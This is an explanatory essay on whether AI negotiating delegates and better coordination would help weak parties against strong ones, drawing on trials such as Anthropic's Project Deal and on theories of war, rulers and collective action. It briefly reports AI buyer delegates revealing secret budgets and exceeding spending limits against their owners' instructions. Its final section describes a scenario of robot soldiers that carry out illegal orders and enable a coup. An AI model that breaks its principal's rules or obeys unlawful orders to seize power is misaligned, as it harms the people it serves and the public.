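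GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen models closed more sales than most, but only by making such large concessions that they earned less in total than sellers who held out for better prices.

Weak models also broke their owners' rules. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 3% for the strongest negotiators. Cheating weak models didn't require any technical skill. Sellers sometimes asked for the buyer's budget, and some buyers revealed it despite instructions to keep it secret unless necessary, then paid more than the retail price.

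These buyers and sellers represented imaginary people, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and their belongings. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its staff $100 each. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their AI delegates then traded on the office messaging system without further human involvement. The delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One delegate bought an employee the same snowboard he already had. Most participants said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the staff did not also trade for themselves in a parallel market, so nobody knows how many of these deals they would have made without the delegates.

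Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average in the real market was between five and six. An item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller's delegate, and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer's. Each amount is about an eighth of the average price. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling.

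### Whether the losing side noticed

Anthropic asked the staff to rate the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. People were slightly more satisfied with their Opus deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

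This is striking because the staff could see their results from all four markets when they answered, whereas someone selling a bicycle in ordinary life would see only the $38. However, bundles of different goods are hard to compare. A group of 28 is also too small to rule out a moderate preference for the better delegate, and the 17 to 11 split leans that way. A gap of two or three dollars is easy to overlook, and people would probably check their rent or salary more carefully. The evidence therefore suggests that people can miss a small disadvantage, but it doesn't show whether they would miss a large one.

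Better instructions, as well as a better model, may give a negotiator an advantage. In Anthropic's trial, people who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better than the others, but instructions made a great difference in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a study by Imas and colleagues in which results also varied substantially with the person giving the instructions. The likeliest explanation is that a strategy somebody has tested and refined helps much more than a casual request to start low. If so, giving everyone the same model would still favour those who could pay an expert to instruct it.

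*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for unequal delegates. One is Krier's idea of guaranteeing everyone a basic service, and the other is certifying delegates, so that people can choose to deal only with those whose delegates are about as capable as their own. Certification could help someone selling a bicycle, who can wait for another buyer, but it would do little for a tenant in the factory's town, where the owner rents out many of the homes. The paper also argues that delegates could reduce online platforms' power over their users, so unequal delegates might still leave some people better off than they are today.

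People who negotiate through an AI delegate may get less generous offers than if they negotiated themselves. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports an experiment in which players offered 3.2 to 3.3 points on average to opponents labelled as human, but only 2.4 to 2.6 to those labelled as AI. They did this even when the experimenters presented the AI as acting on someone's behalf. The effect on earnings was small, at about £0.07 in agreements between two players.

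### Stakes, force and time

Participants in these trials had little at stake. The Habermas Machine's statements were not binding, and Anthropic's staff were trading household goods with colleagues. People who might lose a home or a business would have more reason to lie to a mediator, pay for a better delegate or attack the other side's delegate.

Nobody in the trials could use force or withhold something the other side needed. A negotiator who walked away from the simulated tenancy lost only the points on offer, while a real tenant who walks away still needs somewhere to live. The trials therefore show what happens when one side bargains better, but not when one side can make refusal painful.

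The agreements also ended almost as soon as the delegates made them. Anthropic's staff met and swapped their goods, and in the simulations there was nothing to deliver. No delegate had to check whether a developer was still sharing his profits five years later, or whether a rival state was still keeping to a limit on weapons. Each pair of negotiators in the competition met only once, so the one that cheated never faced the same opponent again.

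Finally, each agreement involved few people. The 400 participants in Microsoft's simulated market dealt with each other in pairs. Tessler and colleagues think their method could work for hundreds of people, but they tested it on groups of about five, who had no money to divide. No trial required fifty homeowners to agree unanimously on a price, which is in theory the kind of bargain least likely to succeed.

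## If agreements were cheap, would the strong still get more?

The strong would probably still get more. Agreements that were easy to make would spare both sides the losses of fighting, but the terms would still depend on what each side would get without an agreement, known as its disagreement point. A weak party gets better terms if it gains a legal right, a better chance of winning a fight, or somewhere else to go. Some writers hope the strong will stop pressing their advantage anyway, because AI could make everyone so rich that taking more would not be worth the risk.

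### Shares without a fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight, since wars destroy things that the two sides could have divided between them. He treated war as a gamble. Suppose a strong country and a weak one both claim territory worth 100. The strong country would win a war with probability 0.8, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting whatever the outcome. On average, war would leave the strong country with 80 minus 10, or 70, and the weak country with 20 minus 10, or 10. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives the strong country between 70 and 90 to war.

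Fearon's model does not predict where in this range they will settle. If they split the 20 they save by not fighting, the strong country gets 80 and the weak one 20, which matches their chances of winning. A country with a better AI delegate might get more than this, but only within the range, and the range depends on what would happen in a war:

| Strong country's chance of winning | Cost of war to strong / weak | Result of war for strong / weak | Strong country's share in deals both prefer | Shares if they split the savings evenly |
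|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 / 10 | 70 / 10 | 70 to 90 | 80 / 20 |
| 0.8 | 10 / 20 | 70 / 0 | 70 to 100 | 85 / 15 |
| 0.5 | 10 / 10 | 40 / 40 | 40 to 60 | 50 / 50 |

In the second row, war would hurt the weak country more, perhaps because its cities are near the border, so it settles for less even though it is no more likely to lose. In the third row, its chance of winning rises to 0.5 and its share rises from 20 to 50, although negotiating is no easier than before.

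The weak country still gains a lot by avoiding a war, getting 20 instead of 10. But it gains only if the two countries would otherwise have fought. The tenants in the factory's town mostly keep quiet because they are afraid of losing their homes, so making agreements easier would not prevent a fight there. They could still gain from a deal over the filter, but their fear would make the terms worse for them.

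The model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling on war and that they can divide what they are fighting over, or that one can compensate the other with money. Fearon considers these assumptions mild. He deliberately leaves out leaders who profit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer. If war cost the strong country's ruler only 1, he would refuse any share below 79. Some prizes, such as a throne, also seem impossible to divide. The rivals could draw lots, with the odds weighted by their strength, but the loser might go to war anyway. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

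### Why rational governments still fight

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, something must stop them from finding or keeping it. One obstacle is private information. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. According to Fearon, Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said so, and Japan could not reveal its plans as proof without making them less likely to work.

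Making communication easier does not solve this problem. Fearon analyses a game in which the strong country makes one final demand without knowing how much a war would cost the weak one. If this cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, and the other numbers are as before, the strong country demands 85 by his formula. The weak country fights if war would cost it less than 5, so the chance of war is 25%. The strong country could have guaranteed peace by demanding 80, but the riskier demand brings it 81.25 on average. Letting the weak country send a message first changes nothing, because it would say that war would cost it little whether or not this was true.

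A trusted AI auditor could confirm how much a war would cost the weak country, which a message cannot do. The strong country would then demand 80 plus that cost, the most the weak country would accept, and they would not fight. But the strong country's average result would rise from 81.25 to 90, while the weak country's would fall from about 15.6 to 10. The weak country had been benefiting from its opponent's uncertainty, so it would have no reason to accept the audit unless it got some of the savings from peace. If the two split these evenly, it would get 20 on average.

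The other obstacle is that a country may not be able to trust a deal to last. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps it for the rest of that time. The two countries are equally strong this year, but from next year one will have an 80% chance of winning. Sharing the income equally for ten years would give each country 500, while a war now would give each 490 on average. But the rising country could expect 710 from a war next year, so it would no longer settle for half of the remaining 900. The declining country might then get as little as 170. Even if it received the whole 100 this year, its total would be 270, so it does better by fighting now.

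Nobody in this example is hiding anything, so an auditor would not help. Fearon thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength made them more willing to risk war in 1914, though he doubts that this fear alone caused the war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to a state that is close to developing superintelligent AI, and concludes that commitment problems would create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A rising country can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

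### Bargaining with a ruler

Commitment problems also arise between governments and their subjects. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why societies keep policies that make them poorer than they need to be. If Coase's reasoning worked in politics, people could pay their rulers to adopt better policies. The country would then become as rich as possible, and the rulers' power would affect only their share of the wealth.

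Acemoglu argued that this fails because rulers cannot bind themselves to a deal when nobody above them can enforce it. For example, a king might take 60 of the 100 that his country produces each year. If his subjects could trust him not to seize what they built, they would invest and produce 200. They could then pay him a fixed 90 a year, leaving him with 30 more than before and themselves with 70 more. But once they have built their mills, he can take 150 instead. They expect this, so they do not build. They could also offer him a pension of 90 a year to give up the throne, but without an army he could not make them pay it. The country stays poor even though everyone knows about a better arrangement and negotiating it would cost nothing.

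Slightly better ways of holding rulers to their promises may not help much. In the laboratory experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*, the group's total gains increased significantly only when the players' ability to commit improved greatly.

Krier offers two responses to Acemoglu's objection. First, bargaining between AI delegates would create public prices for many things that have none today, and he thinks it is harder to steal something when everyone can see what it is worth. Second, governments should automate much of their own oversight, using AI to audit public spending, detect corruption and notice when regulators start serving the industries they regulate. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach could still bribe an official, but an audit might expose the bribe, and the public could compare it with what he would have had to offer them.

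These measures would be useful where somebody can act on what the audits find. A mayor who sold public land to a friend for a tenth of its recorded price might lose an election or go to prison. A king who appoints the judges has much less to fear. His subjects might know how much he had taken and still be unable to get it back. He could also switch off the audits, use them against his opponents, or use public prices to find what was most worth seizing. So Krier's proposals would mostly strengthen existing limits on power. They would do little to restrain a ruler who faces none, unless the information helped his subjects to resist him together.

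### Who starts with the rights

Where courts work well, a person's disagreement point depends largely on their legal rights. In the factory example, cheap bargaining gains the neighbours $20,000 a year if they have to pay the owner to run a filter. If the law gives them a right to clean air, they gain $100,000 a year, so the right is worth another $80,000 to them.

Krier accepts that who holds the rights at the start affects who ends up richer, however easy bargaining becomes. He also accepts that it can affect the amount of pollution, since a poor farmer who needs cash now may sell a rich factory the right to pollute.

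Suppose a household can pay at most $500 a year for clean air, but would want at least $2,000 to give it up. Polluting that air is worth $1,000 a year to the factory. If the factory has the right to pollute, the household cannot afford to stop it. If the household has the right to clean air, the factory will not pay enough to buy it. Economists would call both outcomes efficient, because no further deal would benefit both sides. A more desperate household might accept $800 and end up with dirty air under either law.

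Psychology can have a similar effect. People often demand far more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it, a tendency economists call the endowment effect. Krier leaves open whether AI delegates should correct for it. The choice would affect how the gains are divided. If a delegate talked a homeowner out of her attachment to a quiet street, a developer could buy her consent for less.

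Helping poor people to organise would remove only part of their disadvantage. Krier complains that a polluter is more likely to get away with building something awful in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, a wealthy area near New York. A coalition of AI delegates could get the favela's residents much more than they would get alone. But people who badly need money will often accept a smaller payment, so a factory looking for the cheapest place to pollute might still choose the favela. This would remain true even if every resident had an excellent delegate, but it would change if they had more money or a right to clean air that they could not sell.

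### Drexler's argument from abundance

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) gives a reason the strong might choose not to take all they can. If AI made the world a thousand times richer, he argues, having nearly everything would be only slightly better than having a fair share, and trying to take nearly everything would be dangerous.

For illustration, he assumes that the benefit people get from resources rises with the logarithm of the amount, so each doubling of wealth adds the same benefit for rich and poor. Suppose two countries have 0.5 each, and the total then grows from 1 to 1,000. If they share it equally, each becomes 1,000 times richer and gains ln 1,000 = 6.91. If one takes 90%, it becomes 1,800 times richer and gains ln 1,800 = 7.50, only about 9% more. If a failed attempt to take 90% would leave it with its original 0.5, the attempt must have more than a 92% chance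 of success to be worth trying.

If the total grew by only 50%, a country would gain 0.41 from an equal share and 0.99 from a 90% share. A grab would then be worth trying with a 41% chance of success. So Drexler's argument can restrain governments only if they expect enormous growth. In 2018, Drexler thought policymakers were not yet ready to discuss it seriously.

They also have to believe that a conflict would cost them that growth. Suppose a country whose grab failed would still get 10% of the new total. Even then, it would be 200 times richer than before, so the grab would be worth trying if the chance of success were above 73%. This threshold would be the same with growth of 50%, because when benefits are logarithmic, multiplying all outcomes by the same number does not change which gamble is better. Drexler's argument is therefore most convincing for wars that would destroy factories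 and power stations. It is weaker for a political faction that could lose a struggle for control and still live comfortably in a booming economy.

Abundance might also bring peace without much equality. If the weak country would be left with 0.5 without a deal, even 1 out of the 1,000 would double what it would otherwise have. A strong country that could make a final offer might therefore keep 999. Drexler would answer that this is a foolish risk, and on his assumptions it is, since a 10% chance of refusal would outweigh the benefit of taking so much. But he does not expect everyone to end up equal, and imagines billionaires who still have the most and build starships, while the world's poorest have only orbital spacecraft. *Paretotopian goal alignment* (Drexler, 2024), a later written version, still describes dividing the resources as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's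 loss.

### What people would still fight over

Growth does not make everything more plentiful. Only one country can be the most powerful, and only one house on a street can have the best view. However rich the world became, a ruler who cared only about his share of the total would gamble between getting 90% and 10%, rather than accept half, whenever he had a better than even chance of winning. Drexler thinks it is easier to end poverty than to preserve people's relative status while reducing oppression.

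Security is a bigger problem, because countries can turn resources into weapons. Drexler observes that people object to others having great wealth and security because those others tend to use them at everyone else's expense. A country that accepts 10% of an enormous total might live very well, but its neighbour would have nine times its resources and could demand more later. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns were reluctant partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to put more pressure on them. The refusal led to a destructive war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

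Weapons that favour whoever attacks first make peace even harder to keep. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, the strong country might win with probability 0.9 if it strikes first, but only 0.6 if the weak country does. After costs, the strong country can then expect 80 from attacking first and the weak country 30. Keeping both from attacking would take 110, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon doubts that many wars start for this reason alone. European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of striking first in 1914, yet they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

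If rivals could build the verifiable defences that Drexler proposes, they could enjoy their new wealth without worrying so much about who has more. Without such defences, even a country with no interest in luxury might try to take most of the resources to keep itself safe.

Finally, some people may have ambitions that no amount of resources would satisfy. Anyone's appetite for food is limited, but someone who wanted to fill distant galaxies with copies of himself might value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes such preferences as reasonably likely, though with great uncertainty about what people will want in the long run. If benefits rise in proportion to resources, an equal share in Drexler's example gains a country 499.5 and a 90% share gains it 899.5. A grab is then worth trying once its chance of success reaches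 56%, rather than 92%.

People with unlimited ambitions could still gain a lot from cooperation if they had some aims in common. Forethought imagines a world with $100 trillion to spend, where everyone cares mainly about their own comforts and private projects, but very slightly about creating flourishing new civilisations. If ten billion people own equal shares and can coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the new civilisations, because everyone else matches each person's contribution. Without coordination they spend nothing on them, because each would rather leave the cost to others. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would let people solve this problem with voluntary contracts, but now finds that surprisingly hard to do without taxation.

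If one person controls all $100 trillion, he also spends nothing on the new civilisations. Making agreements easier to reach would not change his mind, because nobody else has anything to offer him in return.

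## Can better coordination let many weak parties restrain a strong one?

Many weak parties can restrain a strong one only if each expects enough of the others to act and the strong party cannot buy some of them off. Easy communication helps people learn what others will do, but it does less to prevent bribery. In the past, preventing bribery has often required an organisation that could punish its own members.

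### Why numbers are not enough

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue interests that all their members share. Suppose a factory's smoke costs 1,000 households $100 a year each. A ban would save them $100,000 a year in total, and campaigning for it would cost $20,000. But a household that gives $20 pays for only a thousandth of the campaign. If that raises the chance of success by a thousandth, the household's expected gain is about ten cents a year, so it waits for others to pay. A filter would cost the factory's owner $60,000 a year, and he can hire a lawyer without asking anyone else to contribute. He may therefore win even though the households together have more at stake.

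Olson gave three reasons why larger groups are less able to act in their common interest. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, any one member is less likely to gain enough to act alone, and organising is harder. AI could make organising much easier, but the other two problems would remain.

Olson thought that large groups that did organise usually relied on rewarding people who contributed or penalising those who didn't. Some American unions made membership a condition of employment. The American Medical Association offered doctors a journal and help with malpractice suits, and could then use their membership fees to lobby. Small groups need such incentives less, because everyone notices who is not helping.

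Olson's theory, taken strictly, predicts less collective action than actually occurs. Millions of people vote and protest although one person hardly affects the result, so many of them must also care about duty, fairness or the company of others. But a ruler may be able to divide even people who are willing to act.

### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In the paper's game, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups to stay in power. The ruler can respect both groups' rights, rob both, or rob one and share the proceeds with the other. The groups then decide separately whether to resist, and the robbery fails only if both resist.

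*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), by the economists Cason and Mui, uses a version with simple numbers. Robbing a group costs it 6 but brings the ruler only 3, because half of what he takes is wasted. Resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it works. If the ruler robs both groups, each should resist if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the other will too. But each may still do nothing if it expects the same of the other.

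The ruler does better to rob only group A and give group B 1 of the 3 he takes. Compared with a ruler who respects everyone's rights, the groups then get:

| Who resists | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | -6 | +1 |
| Only A | -7 | +1 |
| Only B | -6 | 0 |
| Both | -1 | -1 |

If B cares only about its own gains, it will stand aside whatever A does. A knows this and does not resist either, since resisting alone would only add to its losses. A promise from B to help would change nothing, because B would have no reason to keep it.

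B may refuse the bribe if the game goes on indefinitely. Suppose each group resists every robbery as long as the other has always done so, but never helps a group that has once failed to resist. If B takes the bribe now, it gains 2 compared with resisting, but the ruler can then rob both groups in every later round, and B loses 6 each time. Resisting is worthwhile if B values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. The ruler then expects both groups to resist, so he robs neither.

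This is only one possible outcome of the repeated game. If B expects A to stand aside when the ruler turns on B, B should take the bribe, and the ruler can rob A for ever. *A Theory of Political Favoritism and Internal Conflicts* (Camboni and Porcellacchia, 2020) describes a more durable version of the same tactic. The government ranks its subjects and gives the stronger groups higher status and lower taxes, which makes it harder for everyone to unite against taxation.

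### What a shared rule changes

The two groups may disagree about whether the ruler has done anything wrong. If he puts a special tax on wine merchants, landowners may see it as legitimate. A public rule that no ruler may impose a tax without an assembly's consent gives both groups the same test. The landowners know that the merchants would recognise an illegal tax on land, and the merchants know that the landowners know this. Each group can then be more confident of the other's help, even if neither likes the other.

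A rule restrains a ruler only if people act on it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can do much of the enforcing, for example by refusing to deal with someone who breaks the rules. To do this, they need an institution that decides what deserves punishment, with rules that are public, clear, stable and general enough for people to predict how others will apply them.

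Shared rules can also influence the people who carry out a ruler's orders. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that widely known human rights laws help officials predict whether their colleagues will take part in an abuse. A police officer who refuses alone to beat prisoners may lose his job. If he expects most of his unit to refuse too, refusing is much less risky, and the ruler may have nobody to carry out the beatings.

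### What happens when people can compare intentions

Cason and Mui tested the game in experiments with volunteers playing for money. In the version closest to a single encounter, with new partners every round, leaders robbed someone 92.5% of the time. When the two responders could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, this fell to 75.3%. It fell below 45% when they could also stay together for fifty rounds. The messages were not binding, so people who cared only about money should have ignored them.

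The messages worked because some people were willing to lose money to stop a robbery, and could now identify each other. The favoured person's message mattered most. If that person did not signal resistance, both people resisted at most 4% of the time. If both signalled it, both resisted in 48% to 70% of cases. A fuller conversation may help more than a simple signal. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), Cason and Mui found that free-form messages raised successful joint resistance from 15% to 58%.

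The leaders also learned to target people who had resisted. In one set of games, the favoured person resisted alone in the opening round nine times, and in eight of those cases the leader made that person the next victim. Cason and Mui then shuffled the responders' labels every round, so the leader could not tell who had resisted before. Joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, although the responders still could not communicate. In some sessions, the earlier experiment *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007) let leaders read the responders' messages, and the leaders used them to choose whom to rob. A tool that helps people find allies could therefore make them worse off if it also shows a ruler who they are.

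These leaders could take money from people but could not imprison them, and only two responders had to coordinate. Cason and Mui found similar results when each player was a small group rather than an individual. But two groups that can each veto a robbery are in a much stronger position than 10,000 individuals, none of whom is needed for success.

### Coalitions in foraging bands

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that coalitions of the weak restrained the strong long before states existed. In chimpanzee groups, a dominant male can usually bully the others. Boehm found that in many foraging bands, often of only a few dozen people, the members instead combine to keep down anyone who tries to dominate them. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy".

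They generally begin with mild measures. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people belittle a hunter's kill to keep him from becoming arrogant. Boehm also retells the story of Cephu, a Mbuti hunter in the Congo who secretly placed his net ahead of everyone else's. The others mocked him and told him he could leave, and he gave up his meat.

If ridicule fails, the band may abandon the offender or kill him. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded a case in which a !Kung community ambushed a man who had killed several people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, men and women stabbed the body. This spread the responsibility, so his relatives had no single killer to blame.

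Such bands avoid many of the difficulties of large groups because everyone can talk to everyone else, a freeloader is easy to spot, and most people agree about what counts as bullying. They also have protections that do not depend on coalitions. The anthropologist James Woodburn pointed out in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) that every man in the bands he discussed had weapons that could kill a person, and that people could easily move to another camp. A would-be ruler therefore risked being shot in his sleep or losing his followers. The tenants in the factory's town cannot leave so easily, and the owner's wealth gives him an advantage that no hunter had.

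Boehm's critics doubt both his explanation and how far it applies. In a 1994 reply to his earlier work, David Erdal and Andrew Whiten argued that much of the equality he describes comes from individuals watching each other and demanding their share, rather than from the group ruling over its leaders. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow dispute the idea that people lived in egalitarian bands until farming began, and describe societies that switched between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki (2022) also think some foragers of the last ice age probably lived in large, settled and unequal communities. More recently, fishing peoples on the north-west coast of North America had nobles and slaves without farming.

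The bands are good evidence that coalitions can restrain powerful individuals in small groups, but they don't show that people will normally form such coalitions. Men in many of these bands had more say than women, so the coalitions did not always protect everyone equally.

### Merchants against rulers

When a medieval merchant took his goods to a foreign port, its ruler could seize them or let local people rob him. But the ruler also wanted merchants to keep coming, because he earned tolls from their trade. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast asked in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994) why this incentive was not enough to protect merchants.

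A ruler can profit from robbing a single merchant if losing that merchant's trade barely reduces his tolls. Suppose 100 merchants together pay him 600 a year in tolls, and each carries goods worth 40. If he robs one and that merchant never returns, the others sell a little more, so the ruler loses only 1 a year in tolls. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth about 10 today, so he gains by taking the 40. He can repeat this with other merchants until so few remain that the tolls he would lose by robbing another are worth more than the goods.

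A boycott by all 100 merchants would cost the ruler 600 a year, a loss with a present value of about 6,000. Robbing them all would bring him only 4,000, so the threat of a full boycott should protect them. The merchants first need to hear about each robbery and agree that it was one. But good information is not enough, because an embargo makes trade more profitable for anyone who breaks it. Prices rise when few goods reach the port, and the ruler can offer a merchant low tolls and special protection to return.

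Greif, Milgrom and Weingast concluded that merchants needed an organisation that could punish its own members for trading during an embargo. They argued that some merchant guilds did this, and that rulers sometimes welcomed these guilds. A ruler who could not credibly promise to treat merchants fairly would attract more trade if the merchants could punish him.

The Hanseatic League, an association of mainly German trading towns, imposed an embargo on Bruges in 1358 after its merchants complained that the city had not protected them and had violated their privileges. The League threatened any member town or merchant who broke the embargo with permanent expulsion. Bruges tried to divide its opponents by offering privileges to individual towns. Kampen, a non-member, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. In 1360, Bruges came to terms and granted privileges in enough detail to prevent it from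 reinterpreting them later.

The merchants could win because Bruges needed their trade and they could take it elsewhere. They were also much easier to organise than a town's population, since they already belonged to communities that could exclude them from future business. In contrast, the historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues in *Institutions and European Trade* (2011) that merchant guilds mainly sought monopolies for their members, often at the expense of consumers and other traders, and that rulers could provide security without them. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a group can use its power to exclude people to enforce an embargo or to protect a cartel.

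### Mass protest

Modern protest movements have to coordinate far more people, usually without any power to expel them. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

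Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to participation. More people can join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to include friends and relatives of soldiers and officials. In Serbia in October 2000, many police officers disobeyed orders to stop the crowds who forced Slobodan Milošević from power. In *The political power of civil society*, Desierto and Koyama use a formal model to show that groups including both ordinary citizens and political insiders are most effective at winning reform. Groups of ordinary citizens alone are least effective, because they can remove a ruler only indirectly, by causing enough trouble that insiders desert him.

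The comparison does not prove that nonviolence caused the difference. People may choose violence where a government is so brutal that peaceful protest looks hopeless, and such governments would be harder to defeat by any method. The data also leave out movements that governments crushed before they grew large enough to count. Protests with a huge turnout can also fail. In 2011, more than 6% of Bahrain's population joined protests at their peak, but the monarchy survived with help from Saudi troops.

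Protest has since become more common and less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65% in the 1990s. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8%. The decline happened as phones and social media made it much easier to call people onto the streets.

Chenoweth thinks governments have become better at dividing and discrediting movements, but the movements have changed too. Average peak participation fell from about 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Movements also rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other methods that cost a government money. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that easy organising can be a weakness. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport,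 food and speakers, and in the process built an organisation that could make decisions under pressure. A movement that fills a square within days may have no trusted way to choose its next step or negotiate.

Better communication seems to bring more people out to protest. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei compared small areas across Africa from 1998 to 2012 as mobile phone networks spread. Companies might have built networks first in places that were already more likely to protest, so they used differences in how often lightning strikes to isolate the effect of coverage. Frequent lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage, but should have little other effect on politics.

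They found that phones increased protest mainly when the economy was doing badly. When growth fell by about four percentage points, protests rose roughly 10% to 20% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. Survey answers suggested that this was because people with phones were better informed about the economy and responded more strongly when others around them were protesting.

Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the Russian social network VK in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020). VK's founder attended Saint Petersburg State University, and the network's earliest users were mostly his fellow students. Cities that happened to send more students there during his years therefore tended to have more VK users later. The researchers compared these cities with others that had sent more students a few years earlier or later, which let them separate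 the network's effect from the effect of having more educated residents.

Russians protested in December 2011 over fraud in parliamentary elections. A 10% increase in the share of a city's population using the social network VK raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. Support for the government was higher where more people used VK, so VK does not seem to have increased protests by turning people against the government. Cities whose users were more evenly split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, as one would expect if people used social networks to coordinate.

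Neither study shows that the extra protests restrained anyone. The Russian government did not rerun the election, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency the following March. Enikolopov and colleagues also found some evidence that places with more VK users later received less money from the central government. This resembles how leaders in the laboratory targeted people who had resisted. Governments can also use the same networks to find protesters.

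### Ten thousand delegates

Krier expects the delegates of his 10,000 residents to form their coalition against the factory "in a nanosecond". The studies of phones and VK support part of this claim. If a chat network can bring more people onto the streets, delegates that contact every household and draft a common demand should also help residents organise. Easier organising should help large groups more than small ones, since a handful of factory owners can already arrange a meeting.

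Delegates could go further by making pledges conditional. A household might promise to join a rent strike only if 8,000 others did. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, the first willing to riot alone, the next if one other person does, the next if two do, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, only the first person riots, although the crowd is almost identical. Software that privately collected everyone's conditions could find households willing to act together without asking any of them to go first. A household could still refuse to pledge, hoping that enough others would.

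The experience of the Hanseatic merchants suggests that holding such a coalition together would be harder. The factory's owner could offer 4,000 tenants lower rents if they left the coalition. A loyal delegate would probably advise its household to accept, because one household's departure would hardly affect the outcome. The coalition would therefore need a binding agreement with some penalty for breaking it, which would make membership less voluntary once people had joined.

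Enforceable contracts could make a large difference in Weingast's game by letting group A pay group B to help it resist the ruler. A loses 6 if the ruler robs it and only 1 if both groups resist, so it would pay up to 5 for B's help. B would give up a bribe of 1 and spend 1 on resisting, so it would help for anything over 2. Even if the ruler offered B all 3 that he took from A, B would resist for a little over 4, which A could still pay. A can outbid him because half of what it loses is wasted. If he gained the full 6, he could offer B more than A could match and still make a profit.

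Someone has to enforce such a contract. A ruler's courts are unlikely to make A pay B for resisting the ruler, although A could leave the money in advance with a third party beyond the ruler's reach. The factory's neighbours could enforce their contract more easily if their courts were independent of the factory's owner. Their coalition would also be safer if the owner could not find out who was organising it.

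Finally, the residents need something to withhold. Merchants could deprive Bruges of trade, and factory workers can strike if the owner cannot easily replace them. But if the residents neither work for the factory owner nor have a legal right to clean air, he can continue to pollute even if they all object.

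## Could AI increase the advantage of raw power instead?

AI could increase the advantage of raw power, mainly by reducing what the strong need from everyone else. The Hanseatic merchants could restrain Bruges because the city depended on their trade. A government or company that can replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems has less to fear from people who refuse to cooperate. AI may also make it cheaper to watch people and direct them, and it can help cartels coordinate, just as it can help tenants. Each of these worries has good replies, but most hold only under certain conditions.

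### Rulers who need fewer people

Even dictators rely on soldiers and officials who could refuse to help them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that this reliance spreads power through a society. Milošević fell partly because Serbian police officers disobeyed orders. Robots in their place would have disobeyed only if someone had designed them to.

Forethought imagines an army that buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but do not settle which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations. The head of state may have wanted obedient robots for ordinary military reasons, but he now has the means to stage a coup.

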